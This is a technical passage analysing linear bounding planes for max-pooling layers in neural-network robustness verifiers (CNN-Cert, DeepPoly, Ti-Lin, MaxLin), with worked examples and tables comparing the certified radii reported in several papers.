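A plane with slopes can still give a tighter bound than the constant when other parts of the network use the same inputs. Suppose a later layer subtracts the window's maximum from its mean. The lowest possible result is −0.75, which occurs when one input is 1 and the rest are 0. With U, the slopes cancel the mean and the bound is exactly −0.75, while the constant gives −1.

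### An input that barely matters

Unequal ranges can make the planes much looser. Suppose the first three inputs still range from 0 to 1, but the fourth ranges only from 0 to 0.1, perhaps because it comes from a ReLU that can barely turn on. Now γ₀ = 3/13, or about 0.23. This is above the smallest upper bound, so clipping lowers γ to 0.1. The slopes are 0.9 for the first three inputs and 0 for the fourth, so G = 2.7 and η = 1:

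U = 0.9(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 0.1

L = 0.9(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 1.7.

U can reach 2.8 and L can fall to −1.7, although the output always lies between 0 and 1.

The fourth input causes most of this gap, although it hardly affects the maximum. If the algorithm applied its formulas to the first three inputs alone, the upper plane would be (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 + 2/3 and the lower plane (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, about 0.67 apart instead of 1.8. These planes would still bound the maximum of all four inputs, because the upper plane never falls below 2/3 and the fourth input never exceeds 0.1.

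As the fourth input's upper bound shrinks towards 0, the gap grows towards 2. When the upper bound reaches 0, the algorithm discards the input and the gap drops to 0.67. The formulas therefore give the loosest bounds when an input only just avoids being discarded in the first step.

### How the error passes through other layers

In backward substitution, the algorithm replaces each pooled value with one of its planes. For the window of four equal ranges, let c be the output's coefficient in an upper bound on a later neuron. If c is positive, the algorithm uses U, which gives each of the four inputs a coefficient of c/4 and adds 0.75c to the constant. If c is negative, it uses L, which gives the same coefficients but adds nothing to the constant. The lower bound uses the opposite planes, so if both bounds have the same coefficient c, this window widens the gap between them by 0.75|c|.

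These gaps add up over all the windows that feed a neuron. Let v₁ and v₂ be the outputs of two such windows whose inputs vary independently, and let the next layer compute

z = v₁ − v₂ + 1.2.

The true range of z is 0.2 to 2.2, which interval arithmetic would have found exactly, so a ReLU applied to z would change nothing. CNN-Cert's planes give a range of −0.55 to 2.95, which includes negative values, so the ReLU has to be relaxed. At z = 0.2, the relaxation's upper line is at about 0.63 instead of 0.2, which adds to the error already in z.

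Real windows are often less extreme because neighbouring inputs depend on overlapping patches of the image. If raising one input lowers another, the inputs cannot all reach their upper bounds at once, and backward substitution accounts for this.

Errors from earlier layers also enter the pooled bound. Suppose the four inputs of the window come from ReLUs whose own inputs y_i range from −1 to 1. Substituting the chord 0.5(y_i + 1) for each ReLU gives

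U ≤ 0.125(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄) + 1.25.

When all four y_i are 0, the true output is 0 but the bound is 1.25. The ReLU chords contribute 0.5 of this error and the pooling plane contributes 0.75.

The two relaxations interact, so judging the pooling plane alone can be misleading. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* that max pooling usually follows an activation, and that the tightest plane for pooling alone may not be the tightest for the pair.

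A larger perturbation can also loosen the bound, because it widens the input ranges and allows more inputs to be the largest. For four equal ranges of width w, the planes are 0.75w apart. When the perturbation is small enough that the same input in each window always remains the largest, pooling adds no error.

### LeNet with and without pooling

Boopathy and colleagues certified two MNIST networks modelled on LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for recognizing digits. One has max-pooling layers, and the other leaves them out and applies the same convolutions to larger grids. These are the average radii with adaptive ReLU bounds and the average distortions at which an attack succeeded:

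| Norm | Radius, with pooling | Radius, without | Attack, with pooling | Attack, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.0120 | 0.0273 | 0.1705 | 0.1240 |
| l2 | 0.0654 | 0.2051 | 5.1327 | 3.7831 |
| l1 | 0.1794 | 0.6655 | 21.6101 | 22.2273 |

The certified l-infinity radius is 2.3 times as large without pooling, even though attacks on the network without pooling succeeded with 27% less distortion. The pooled network's certified radius is 7% of the distortion at which the attack succeeded, compared with 22% for the network without pooling. This suggests that the pooling planes account for much of the smaller radius.

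Two other results in the same table are consistent with this explanation. Switching from parallel to adaptive ReLU lines increased the l-infinity radius by 17% without pooling but only 6% with it, as we would expect if ReLUs cause a smaller share of the error in the pooled network. With adaptive lines, CNN-Cert's l2 radius was three times that of the weight-norm method without pooling (over 10 images), but almost the same with pooling (0.0678 versus 0.0672, over 100 images). With parallel lines, CNN-Cert's l2 radius for the pooled network was 0.0638, slightly smaller than the weight-norm radius.

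The CLEVER estimates suggest instead that the pooled network is more fragile and that most of the difference in radius is real. They put the l-infinity robustness at 0.0714 with pooling and 0.1261 without. However, the estimate of 0.1261 is above the 0.1240 at which the attack succeeded, so it must be too high for at least some images. The attack results have a weakness too, because an attack may come closer to the minimum distortion on one network than on the other.

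Boopathy and colleagues treat the difference in radius as a possible effect of architecture, as they do with batch normalization. The comparison cannot separate that effect from a loose relaxation, because their code loads the two versions as separately trained models with different weights. Removing the pooling layers also enlarges the later layers and adds ReLUs. In a controlled test in their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues kept a LeNet fixed and changed only the pooling planes, which raised the average l-infinity radius from 0.0120 to 0.0209.

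## Which max-pooling bounds are tighter, and by how much?

Several newer rules bound a max-pooling window more tightly than CNN-Cert does. A rule called MaxLin gave average certified radii 36% to 111% larger than CNN-Cert's on the same networks, with only the pooling planes changed. No rule is best in every case. MaxLin and another rule, Ti-Lin, are equally tight by the usual measure, and each beats the other in some tests.

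### The rules

The inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, … of a pooling window are numbered by their upper bounds u₁, u₂, u₃, …, from largest to smallest. If l₁, the lower bound of x₁, is at least u₂, no other input can exceed x₁, so the output equals x₁ and needs no relaxation. The rules differ in how they treat all other windows.

DeepPoly, a verifier that Singh and colleagues published in 2019, uses the constant u₁ as its upper plane and the input with the largest lower bound as its lower plane. Any input is a valid lower plane because the maximum is at least as large as every input.

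Ti-Lin keeps two inputs in its upper plane:

U(x) = γ + (u₁ − γ)(x₁ − l₁)/(u₁ − l₁) + (u₂ − γ)(x₂ − l₂)/(u₂ − l₂),

where γ is the largest of u₃, l₁ and l₂. In 2025, Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, stated this rule as a theorem with four cases. Three of them correspond to the three possible values of γ, and the fourth covers windows in which one input always wins. An earlier version of the paper, from 2022, has a different title and only three cases, but the planes are the same.

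MaxLin, from the 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the first input:

U(x) = u₂ + (u₁ − u₂)(x₁ − l₁)/(u₁ − l₁).

For the lower plane, Ti-Lin and MaxLin both take the input whose range has the highest midpoint.

CNN-Cert's formula produces all three of these upper planes if we change γ and drop every input whose upper bound is at most γ. Setting γ = u₁ gives DeepPoly's constant, and γ = u₂ gives MaxLin's plane. The plane is a valid upper bound for any γ that is at least as large as every lower bound. For each remaining input x_i, γ plus that input's term is a line that rises from γ at x_i = l_i to u_i at x_i = u_i. Since γ ≥ l_i, this line never falls below x_i. The other terms are never negative, so the full plane is also at least x_i. The plane is at least γ too, and no dropped input can exceed γ.

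Lorenz and colleagues built 3DCertify on DeepPoly in 2021 to verify networks that classify 3D point clouds. It searches for its upper plane instead of using a formula. It lists the candidate planes with the double description method, which converts the corners of a shape into the planes that enclose it. According to Xiao and colleagues, it then computes an upper bound for each candidate and keeps the best one.

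### A window with unequal ranges

Suppose the four inputs of a window range from 0 to 4, 0 to 2, 0 to 1 and 0 to 1. CNN-Cert first computes γ₀ = 3/2.75, or about 1.09, and clipping lowers this to 1. The rules then give these planes:

| Rule | Upper plane | At the centre | Highest value | Lower plane | At the centre | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 | 1 | −1 |
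| DeepPoly | 4 | 4 | 4 | any one input | 0.5 to 2 | 0 |
| Ti-Lin | 0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | 5 | x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| MaxLin | 0.5x₁ + 2 | 3 | 4 | x₁ | 2 | 0 |

DeepPoly's lower plane depends on how the program breaks ties, because all four lower bounds are 0.

The true maximum averages about 2.18 over the box, and a plane's average equals its value at the centre. On average, CNN-Cert's upper plane is therefore 0.82 too high and its lower plane is 1.18 too low. Ti-Lin has the same upper plane here, but its lower plane is only 0.18 too low. MaxLin uses the same lower plane as Ti-Lin, and its upper plane has the same average error as the other two but peaks at 4 instead of 5. So in this window, most of the improvement over CNN-Cert comes from the lower plane.

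When all four inputs range from 0 to 1, DeepPoly, Ti-Lin and MaxLin all have the constant 1 as their upper plane. This is the tighter bound in the earlier example.

### What "tightest" means

The Ti-Lin papers call a plane neuron-wise tightest if the volume between it and the maximum function is as small as possible. For an upper plane, minimizing this volume means minimizing the plane's value at the centre of the box.

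The comparison of two opposite corners, which gave a limit of 1 for four equal ranges, also works in general. Where x₁ is at its upper bound and every other input is at its lower bound, the true maximum is u₁. At the opposite corner it is u₂, unless x₁ always wins. A valid upper plane must be at least this high at both corners, so its value at the centre, halfway between them, is at least

(u₁ + u₂)/2.

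In the window above, this is 3.

MaxLin's plane reaches this minimum, because its value at the centre is u₂ + (u₁ − u₂)/2 = (u₁ + u₂)/2. Ti-Lin's plane has the same value there, because γ cancels in γ + (u₁ − γ)/2 + (u₂ − γ)/2. The two rules therefore tie in every window. Any γ between Ti-Lin's choice and u₂ gives another plane with the same average height.

By the 2025 paper's definition, MaxLin's upper plane is neuron-wise tightest, like Ti-Lin's. However, the paper describes Ti-Lin as the first neuron-wise tightest rule for max pooling and MaxLin as tightest only for a ReLU followed by pooling.

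At the centre of the input ranges, the true maximum equals the largest midpoint, so no valid lower plane can be higher there. Using the input with that midpoint as the lower plane achieves this value. DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower bound, which can give a lower value at the centre. For example, if one input ranges from 0 to 4 and another from 1 to 2, DeepPoly uses the second, which gives 1.5 at the centre, while the first would give 2.

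### Why equal volumes can give different radii

Two planes with the same average height can still tilt differently, and the rest of the network determines which tilt is better. Let M be the maximum of the window with unequal ranges, and consider two possible margins between the predicted class and another class:

| Margin | True minimum | Bound with Ti-Lin | Bound with MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 − M | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
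| 1.5 + x₁ + x₂ − M | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both margins are always positive, so neither prediction can change. MaxLin proves this for the first margin and Ti-Lin for the second.

The first margin depends only on the pooled value, so its bound depends on the peak of the upper plane. MaxLin's plane peaks at u₁, the lowest peak a valid plane can have, while Ti-Lin's peaks at u₁ + u₂ − γ. In the second margin, Ti-Lin's larger slopes cancel more of the positive terms x₁ and x₂.

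Volume is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a plane when nothing else is known, but it cannot show that one rule certifies a larger radius than another.

### A ReLU before the window

Xiao and colleagues designed MaxLin for max-pooling windows whose inputs come from an activation function. They call an upper plane block-wise tightest if it leaves the smallest volume after each input to the window is replaced by its ReLU's upper line. Their second theorem claims that MaxLin's upper plane is block-wise tightest when each ReLU's upper line is the usual chord.

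The printed proof wrongly replaces U(u₁/2, …, uₙ/2), the plane's value at half of each upper bound, with ½U(u₁, …, uₙ). The two are equal only for a plane without a constant term. For 0.5x₁ + 2 with u₁ = 4, the first is 3 and the second is 2. The stated conclusion is that the smallest possible value is half the largest upper bound, which would be 2 here, and that MaxLin attains it, but MaxLin's value is 3.

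The corner argument repairs the theorem. If a ReLU's input ranges from a negative l_i to a positive u_i, its output ranges from 0 to u_i. At the midpoint of the input range, the chord equals u_i/2, the midpoint of the output range. The combined bound's average is therefore the pooling plane's value at the centre, and the smallest possible average is again (u₁ + u₂)/2. Both MaxLin and Ti-Lin attain this minimum.

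The two rules only differ in volume if the verifier gives the window wider ranges than it needs. This happens in a worked example by Xiao and colleagues, where the output of one ReLU ranges from −0.75 to 3, although a ReLU never returns a negative value. The window's other input ranges from 0 to 1. MaxLin's plane is then about

0.53(x₁ + 0.75) + 1,

and after substituting the chords, the bound averages 2.2. Ti-Lin's bound would average 2.3. If the first range started at 0, both would average 2. So the plane in the example isn't block-wise tightest, and replacing the negative lower bound with 0 would improve it at no cost.

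Xiao and colleagues also measured the volume for randomly drawn input ranges, and MaxLin's average was smaller than Ti-Lin's. They see this as confirming the theorem. But the two rules use the same lower plane, and their upper planes are equally tight when ranges start at 0, so the difference probably comes from ranges that extend below 0.

### Writing the maximum with ReLUs

A verifier can also avoid pooling planes altogether, because

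max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

A window of four inputs needs three such steps, for example one for each of two pairs and one to compare the results. Any verifier that handles ReLUs can then handle max pooling. Hashemi and colleagues used this approach in their 2021 verifier OSIP.

The rewriting can be tighter than a pooling plane because it bounds the difference b − a directly. Suppose a = p + q and b = q + r, where p ranges from 1 to 2, q from 0 to 3 and r from 0 to 0.5. Then a ranges from 1 to 5 and b from 0 to 3.5. These ranges overlap because both include q, so all four rules would relax the maximum. But q cancels in the difference, leaving b − a = r − p, which is at most −0.5. The ReLU therefore always outputs 0, and the maximum is exactly a.

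The disadvantage is that the relaxations accumulate. For four inputs that each range from 0 to 1, the chords bound the maxima of the two pairs by

0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 and 0.5(x₃ + x₄) + 0.5.

The difference between the two maxima lies between −1 and 1. Even if the verifier knows this, the third chord brings the bound to

0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 1.

This is 1.5 at the centre, compared with 1.25 for CNN-Cert's plane and 1 for the constant. Each added ReLU layer also needs its own intermediate bounds, which take time to compute.

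Because OSIP's code isn't public, Xiao and colleagues rewrote the pooling layers for the 2025 Ti-Lin paper. They tested the rewritten networks in alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that splits ReLUs into their two states when a single relaxation is too loose. On a small MNIST network with perturbations of size 0.03, 15% of the predictions were proved robust with the rewriting and 50% with Ti-Lin's planes. At 0.02, the rewriting reached 60% in an average of 295 seconds, and Ti-Lin reached 80% in 0.7 seconds. These results are strong evidence against the rewriting on that network, but they don't test OSIP itself, which may include other refinements.

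### More than one plane per window

Backward substitution replaces each pooled value with a single plane, so it can use only one of the planes that tie. A method that passes its constraints to an optimization solver can use several. With both 0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and 0.5x₁ + 2 as upper bounds on M, a linear-programming solver would prove both margins in the earlier table.

Using every useful plane gives the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all combinations of the inputs and their maximum. No linear constraints on one window can be tighter if only the ranges of its inputs are known. The hull still does not account for dependencies between neurons.

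PRIMA, which Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues published in 2022, addresses those dependencies by computing joint constraints on the inputs and outputs of small groups of neurons. For example, if two neurons share pixels and cannot both be at their upper bounds, a joint constraint can exclude that combination, which separate ranges would allow. PRIMA accepts functions of several inputs, including max pooling. The number of constraints can grow exponentially in the worst case, and Xiao and colleagues note that such methods cannot verify large networks within a day per input.

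The choice of pooling plane still matters when the ReLUs have joint constraints. ERAN, a verification toolbox that includes DeepPoly, combines such constraints for ReLUs with 3DCertify's planes for pooling. Xiao and colleagues replaced those planes with Ti-Lin's on 13 networks. The share of predictions that ERAN could prove rose by 1 to 8 percentage points on ten networks and stayed the same on the other three. The 8-point increase was one additional image on a network tested with 12.

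*CAPM* (Bai, 2025) reports a larger improvement over PRIMA using a different approach. It computes bounds for max-pooling networks through a dual network, which runs backward, as in earlier work on certified training. The abstract gives a verification bound of 98%, compared with 76% for PRIMA, 73% for DeepPoly and 8% for DeepZ, an older relative of DeepPoly. It also says CAPM is 40 times as fast as PRIMA and 20 times as fast as DeepPoly. It limits these results to "certain circumstances", so they are best cases rather than averages. CAPM's running time is of order W²NK, where W is the width of the widest layer, N the number of neurons and K the size of the pooling window.

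### Changing only the planes in CNN-Cert

The most direct comparison with CNN-Cert comes from the MaxLin paper. Xiao and colleagues put the planes of Ti-Lin and MaxLin into CNN-Cert's program and left everything else unchanged, including the lines for the activations. These are some of the average radii:

| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | Gain of MaxLin over CNN-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
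| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | l-infinity | 0.01204 | 0.01864 | 0.02093 | 74% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | l-infinity | 0.01318 | 0.01837 | 0.02083 | 58% |
| MNIST, 5 layers | l-infinity | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 | 111% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | l-infinity | 0.00847 | 0.01221 | 0.01666 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | l-infinity | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | l-infinity | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 52% |
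| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | l-infinity | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 66% |
| | l2 | 0.00580 | 0.00939 | 0.00962 | 66% |
| | l1 | 0.01747 | 0.02875 | 0.02934 | 68% |

In a comparison across 15 networks and three norms, MaxLin has the largest average radius in all 45 combinations, and CNN-Cert the smallest. Every rule uses the same weights and activation lines, so the gains must come from the pooling planes. CNN-Cert's planes were therefore a major source of looseness in these networks.

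MaxLin's lead over Ti-Lin varies much more than its lead over CNN-Cert. MaxLin leads Ti-Lin by 49% on the five-layer MNIST network in the l-infinity norm but by only 2% to 4% on Tiny ImageNet. A fixed advantage in volume would not explain this variation, and the two rules have equal volumes if the ranges are accurate.

Each average covers only ten images. Xiao and colleagues defend this by citing the CNN-Cert experiments, in which averages over 1,000 images were similar to averages over ten. They don't report how much the results vary between images, so their data support the direction of the differences better than the exact size. A few images with large radii could account for much of the 111% gain.

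The new planes take almost no time to compute, which only involves finding the largest few bounds in each window. On Tiny ImageNet, all three methods took about three hours per image, nearly all of it spent on backward substitution.

Even with MaxLin, the certified l-infinity radius for LeNet is only about 12% of the distortion at which the attack by Boopathy and colleagues succeeded, up from 7% with CNN-Cert's planes.

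The 2022 version of the Ti-Lin paper claimed far larger gains. Xiao and colleagues give a maximum improvement of 253.54% on max-pooling networks in the abstract, but 235.54% in the introduction and results for what appears to be the same comparison with CNN-Cert, probably because two digits were swapped. In the 2025 version, the maximum gain in radius over CNN-Cert is 69.0%. The rule did not change between the versions, so the drop must come from different networks, test images or code.

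### DeepPoly and 3DCertify

Xiao and colleagues also compared MaxLin with DeepPoly and 3DCertify, this time inside ERAN and only for l-infinity perturbations. Again only the pooling planes differed. These are four of the 11 networks:

| Network | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | MaxLin | Time, 3DCertify | Time, MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small pooling network from ERAN | 0.002802 | 0.003247 | 0.004544 | 1.21 min | 0.58 min |
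| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.009375 | 0.010621 | 0.011272 | 4.44 min | 1.48 min |
| MNIST, LeNet with sigmoid | 0.012122 | 0.014716 | 0.014506 | 1.01 min | 0.20 min |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.001065 | 0.001415 | 0.001440 | 40.44 min | 24.89 min |

MaxLin's radii were 14% to 62% larger than DeepPoly's. Compared with 3DCertify's, they were 40% larger on the first network and at most about 6% larger on the others, except on the sigmoid LeNet, where they were 1.4% smaller. Xiao and colleagues attribute this exception to differences between the networks' weights. Their explanation fits the example with two margins, where the weights after the window determine which plane is better.

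3DCertify's search therefore finds planes nearly as good as MaxLin's on most of these networks, but its total time was 1.2 to 5.1 times MaxLin's.

Results from CNN-Cert's program and ERAN are not directly comparable. With the same MaxLin planes, LeNet with ReLU had an average radius of 0.0209 in CNN-Cert's program and 0.0112 in ERAN. The CNN-Cert test used ten random images, while the ERAN test used the first ten images of the test set. The programs also differ in other ways, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

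Point-cloud networks are a harder test because they take the maximum over all points of an object, which makes their pooling windows very large. Xiao and colleagues tested them with perturbations of size 0.005. For the network with 128 points, MaxLin proved 13 of 88 predictions robust (14.77%), 3DCertify 10 (11.36%), DeepPoly 4 (4.55%) and Ti-Lin 2 (2.27%). Ti-Lin did worse here than DeepPoly's constant, even though its planes have the smallest possible volume. The 2025 Ti-Lin paper only tests point-cloud networks with up to 64 points, where Ti-Lin matches or slightly beats both DeepPoly and 3DCertify.

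### When the verifier splits ReLUs

The ranking of MaxLin and Ti-Lin reverses in a verifier that splits ReLUs. Splitting removes the ReLUs' error, but the pooling relaxation remains.

Xiao and colleagues first compared MaxLin with alpha-beta-CROWN in the 2024 paper, using one CIFAR-10 network, 100 images and perturbations between 0.0007 and 0.0011. They ran MaxLin in ERAN without splitting. It increased the share of proved predictions by up to 9.1% and was up to 96.5 times as fast. A method without splitting can outperform one with splitting only if its relaxations are much better or the other verifier runs out of time. The network is only about 45% accurate, so this result may not apply to other networks.

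For the 2025 paper, Xiao and colleagues put both sets of planes into alpha-beta-CROWN and allowed up to an hour for splitting. These are the shares of predictions that each version proved on four of the 13 networks:

| Network | Default planes | MaxLin | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 9.1% | 68.7% | 85.9% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 4.0% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 63.6% | 74.1% | 90.9% |
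| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 7.1% | 57.1% | 85.7% |

Ti-Lin matched or beat MaxLin on all 13 networks. The paper's headline result is Ti-Lin's largest gain over the default planes, 78.6 percentage points. That gain was on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network and amounts to 11 of the 14 test images. Ti-Lin led MaxLin by four images on the same network.

In the four-layer CIFAR-10 row, the three versions also seem to have run on different sets of images, so the row can't be used to compare them. The 74.1% corresponds to 20 of 27 images, but 63.6% and 90.9% are impossible with 27 images. Both fit a total of 11 or 22.

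On the five-layer MNIST network, alpha-beta-CROWN with the default planes proved a surprisingly low 9.1% of the predictions robust and timed out on 90.9% of the images. DeepPoly proved 90.9% at the same perturbation size without splitting any ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues had to convert the network files for alpha-beta-CROWN, and they advise against comparing results between the two experiments because they say the conversion changed the networks' robustness. The large gains may therefore partly reflect how the verifier handled the converted networks.

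Xiao and colleagues attribute Ti-Lin's advantage to its neuron-wise tightness, which they expect to matter once the ReLUs are exact. Because the volumes are equal, this cannot be the full explanation. A more likely reason is that Ti-Lin's plane depends on two inputs, while MaxLin's depends on only one. With exact ReLUs, the second input adds no chord error, and its coefficient can cancel against other parts of the network, as in the second margin above. Without splitting, each additional input can add another ReLU's error, which favours MaxLin. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

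Xiao and colleagues also propose Hybrid-Lin, which uses MaxLin's plane when a ReLU before the window is bounded above by a chord and Ti-Lin's plane when the ReLUs are exact.

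## How large are the certified radii, and where does the improvement come from?

On purely convolutional networks, CNN-Cert's average l-infinity radii range from 0.015 to 0.049 for MNIST and from 0.002 to 0.007 for CIFAR-10. Across all three norms, its radii are 11% to 36% larger than Fast-Lin's. The gain comes from the adaptive ReLU bounds. Carrying the bounds back as convolutions saves time but does not tighten them.

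### Ten images, one target each

Boopathy and colleagues tested 19 purely convolutional networks, 11 for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10, with two to eight layers of 3 by 3 filters. They trained each network for 10 epochs and chose the training settings based on validation accuracy. They averaged most radii over 10 images. On two networks they repeated the test with 100 images, and the average radii changed by less than 4%.

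Both the certification and the attacks again used one random target class per image. The figures below are therefore targeted radii, which overstate how far an image can be perturbed without its predicted class changing.

These are some of the average l-infinity results:

| Network | CNN-Cert | Fast-Lin | Gain | Attack | CNN-Cert as share of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 0.0416 | 0.0363 | 15% | 0.1145 | 36% |
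| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0491 | 0.0406 | 21% | 0.1488 | 33% |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 5 filters | 0.0244 | 0.0195 | 25% | 0.1394 | 18% |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 0.0237 | 0.0203 | 17% | 0.1641 | 14% |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.0147 | 0.0112 | 31% | 0.1706 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 5 filters | 0.0070 | 0.0063 | 11% | 0.0241 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | 0.0042 | 0.0036 | 17% | 0.0229 | 18% |
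| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 20 filters | 0.0024 | 0.0020 | 20% | 0.0200 | 12% |

CNN-Cert certifies a larger radius than Fast-Lin on all 19 networks in all three norms. The paper's main text reports improvements of around 8% to 20%, but the largest gains are higher, including 36% in the l1 norm on the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters. The certified radius on that network is still small, and the certificate is at its weakest there relative to the attack.

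On MNIST, the attacks needed more distortion to fool the eight-layer networks than the two-layer one, but the certified radius fell by almost half or more. Unless the attacks became much less effective on deeper networks, the bounds loosen with depth.

### The gain comes from the lines

CNN-Cert can also run with Fast-Lin's parallel lines, which separates the effect of the lines from the effect of the convolutional form:

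| Network | Fast-Lin, unrolled | CNN-Cert, parallel lines | CNN-Cert, adaptive lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers | 0.0406 | 0.0406 | 0.0491 |
| MNIST, 8 convolutional layers | 0.0203 | 0.0203 | 0.0237 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 convolutional layers | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0042 |
| MNIST, 2 fully connected layers | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0371 |
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 0.0297 | 0.0297 | 0.0305 |

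When CNN-Cert and Fast-Lin use the same bounding lines, their radii agree to four decimal places. The entire gain comes from switching to adaptive lines, which CROWN already had and with which it gets the same radii as CNN-Cert. CNN-Cert therefore improves on Fast-Lin's radii for ReLU networks but not on CROWN's.

The adaptive lines increase the certified radius by only 2% to 4% on the two fully connected networks, which have just 20 neurons per layer. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced these lines, also found larger improvements on larger networks.

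### Linear programming

Boopathy and colleagues report that CNN-Cert also beats Dual-LP, the method based on linear programming. That holds on the one convolutional network where they ran it. On the small fully connected networks, Dual-LP has the larger radius every time:

| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Dual-LP | CNN-Cert relative to Dual-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers | l-infinity | 0.0491 | 0.0456 | +8% |
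| | l2 | 0.1793 | 0.1653 | +8% |
| | l1 | 0.3363 | 0.3121 | +8% |
| MNIST, 2 fully connected layers | l-infinity | 0.0371 | 0.0372 | 0% |
| | l2 | 0.7892 | 0.9312 | −15% |
| | l1 | 5.4452 | 5.7583 | −5% |
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | l-infinity | 0.0305 | 0.0308 | −1% |
| | l2 | 0.6464 | 0.7179 | −10% |
| | l1 | 4.4258 | 4.5230 | −2% |

In theory, a linear program should always certify a radius at least as large as CNN-Cert's, because it can require each ReLU's output to be at least 0 and at least y at the same time, while CNN-Cert has to pick one lower line. In the two-pixel network from the first section, using both constraints raises the certified radius from 0.683, obtained with the better of the two single lines, to 0.75.

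CNN-Cert's 8% lead therefore probably comes from how Dual-LP was run. If Dual-LP started from looser intermediate bounds, such as Fast-Lin's, its relaxations would be wider than CNN-Cert's from the second layer on. This cannot happen in a network with one hidden layer, because that layer's inputs are linear in the pixels and every method computes their ranges exactly. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not describe how the intermediate bounds for Dual-LP were computed.

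### Tanh, sigmoid and arctan

The largest improvements in the paper are over CROWN on networks with other activation functions. These are the results for eight-layer MNIST networks with five filters per layer:

| Activation | Norm | CNN-Cert | CROWN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | l-infinity | 0.0841 | 0.0827 | 2% |
| | l1 | 0.7319 | 0.7185 | 2% |
| Tanh | l-infinity | 0.0124 | 0.0051 | 146% |
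| | l1 | 0.1719 | 0.0478 | 260% |
| Arctan | l-infinity | 0.0109 | 0.0067 | 62% |
| | l1 | 0.1692 | 0.0801 | 111% |

Boopathy and colleagues attribute these gains to more accurate bounding lines and say that CNN-Cert and CROWN give the same certificate when they use the same lines. CROWN could adopt the better lines without any convolution-specific techniques.

The choice of line matters so much here because the rules for S-shaped functions allow many different lines. Where tanh curves downward, Zhang and colleagues accept any tangent as the upper line. For an input between 1 and 3, the tangent at 1 reaches 1.60 when the input is 3, where tanh is 0.995. The tangent at 2 reaches only 1.03 there, and it is only 0.13 too high when the input is 1. Both tangents are valid, but the first would add much more error to every later layer.

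As with the residual networks, we can't rank the activation functions by these radii, even though the sigmoid network's l-infinity radius is 3.5 times that of the ReLU network with the same layout. A network that gives every image the same label has an unlimited radius, however inaccurate it is. Boopathy and colleagues left out the seven-layer sigmoid networks because they were inaccurate, so accuracy did vary between activations.

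One row in the appendix is probably mislabelled. It lists a five-layer MNIST network with an adaptive l-infinity radius of 0.0070, but its ReLU figures match those of the five-layer CIFAR-10 network almost exactly. The five-layer MNIST network has a radius of 0.0305.

### A cheaper bound that is sometimes larger

The product of weight norms takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to compute. Weng and colleagues had found its radii far worse than Fast-Lin's, and Boopathy and colleagues call it very loose. On shallow convolutional networks, that depends on the norm:

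| MNIST network, 5 filters | Norm | CNN-Cert | Product of weight norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | l-infinity | 0.0416 | 0.0071 |
| | l2 | 0.1572 | 0.2574 |
| | l1 | 0.3266 | 0.9868 |
| 3 layers | l2 | 0.2225 | 0.1219 |
| | l1 | 0.5061 | 0.1698 |
| 8 layers | l2 | 0.0877 | 0.0017 |

With two layers, the simple bound is 1.6 times as large as CNN-Cert's in l2 and three times as large in l1. It is also larger in both norms on the batch-normalized network discussed earlier. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that CNN-Cert consistently gave tighter bounds than other methods in the experiments.

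A small example shows how this can happen. Let an image have 100 pixels, all at 0, and let the network output the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over all pixels. With a budget of ε in any of the three norms, each pixel taken alone can move between −ε and ε. Every ReLU therefore gets the upper line 0.5(xᵢ + ε), and the constants of the 100 lines add up to 50ε. The results are:

| Norm | True maximum | Linear relaxation | Product of weight norms |
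|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 100ε | 100ε | 100ε |
| l2 | 10ε | 55ε | 10ε |
| l1 | ε | 50.5ε | ε |

The relaxation loses nothing in the l-infinity norm, because all pixels can change by ε at once. In the l1 norm, the changes across all pixels can total at most ε, so if one pixel changes by ε, the others can't change at all. The individual neurons' ranges don't reflect this shared limit, so each neuron's linear bound allows for a change that only one of them could undergo at a time.

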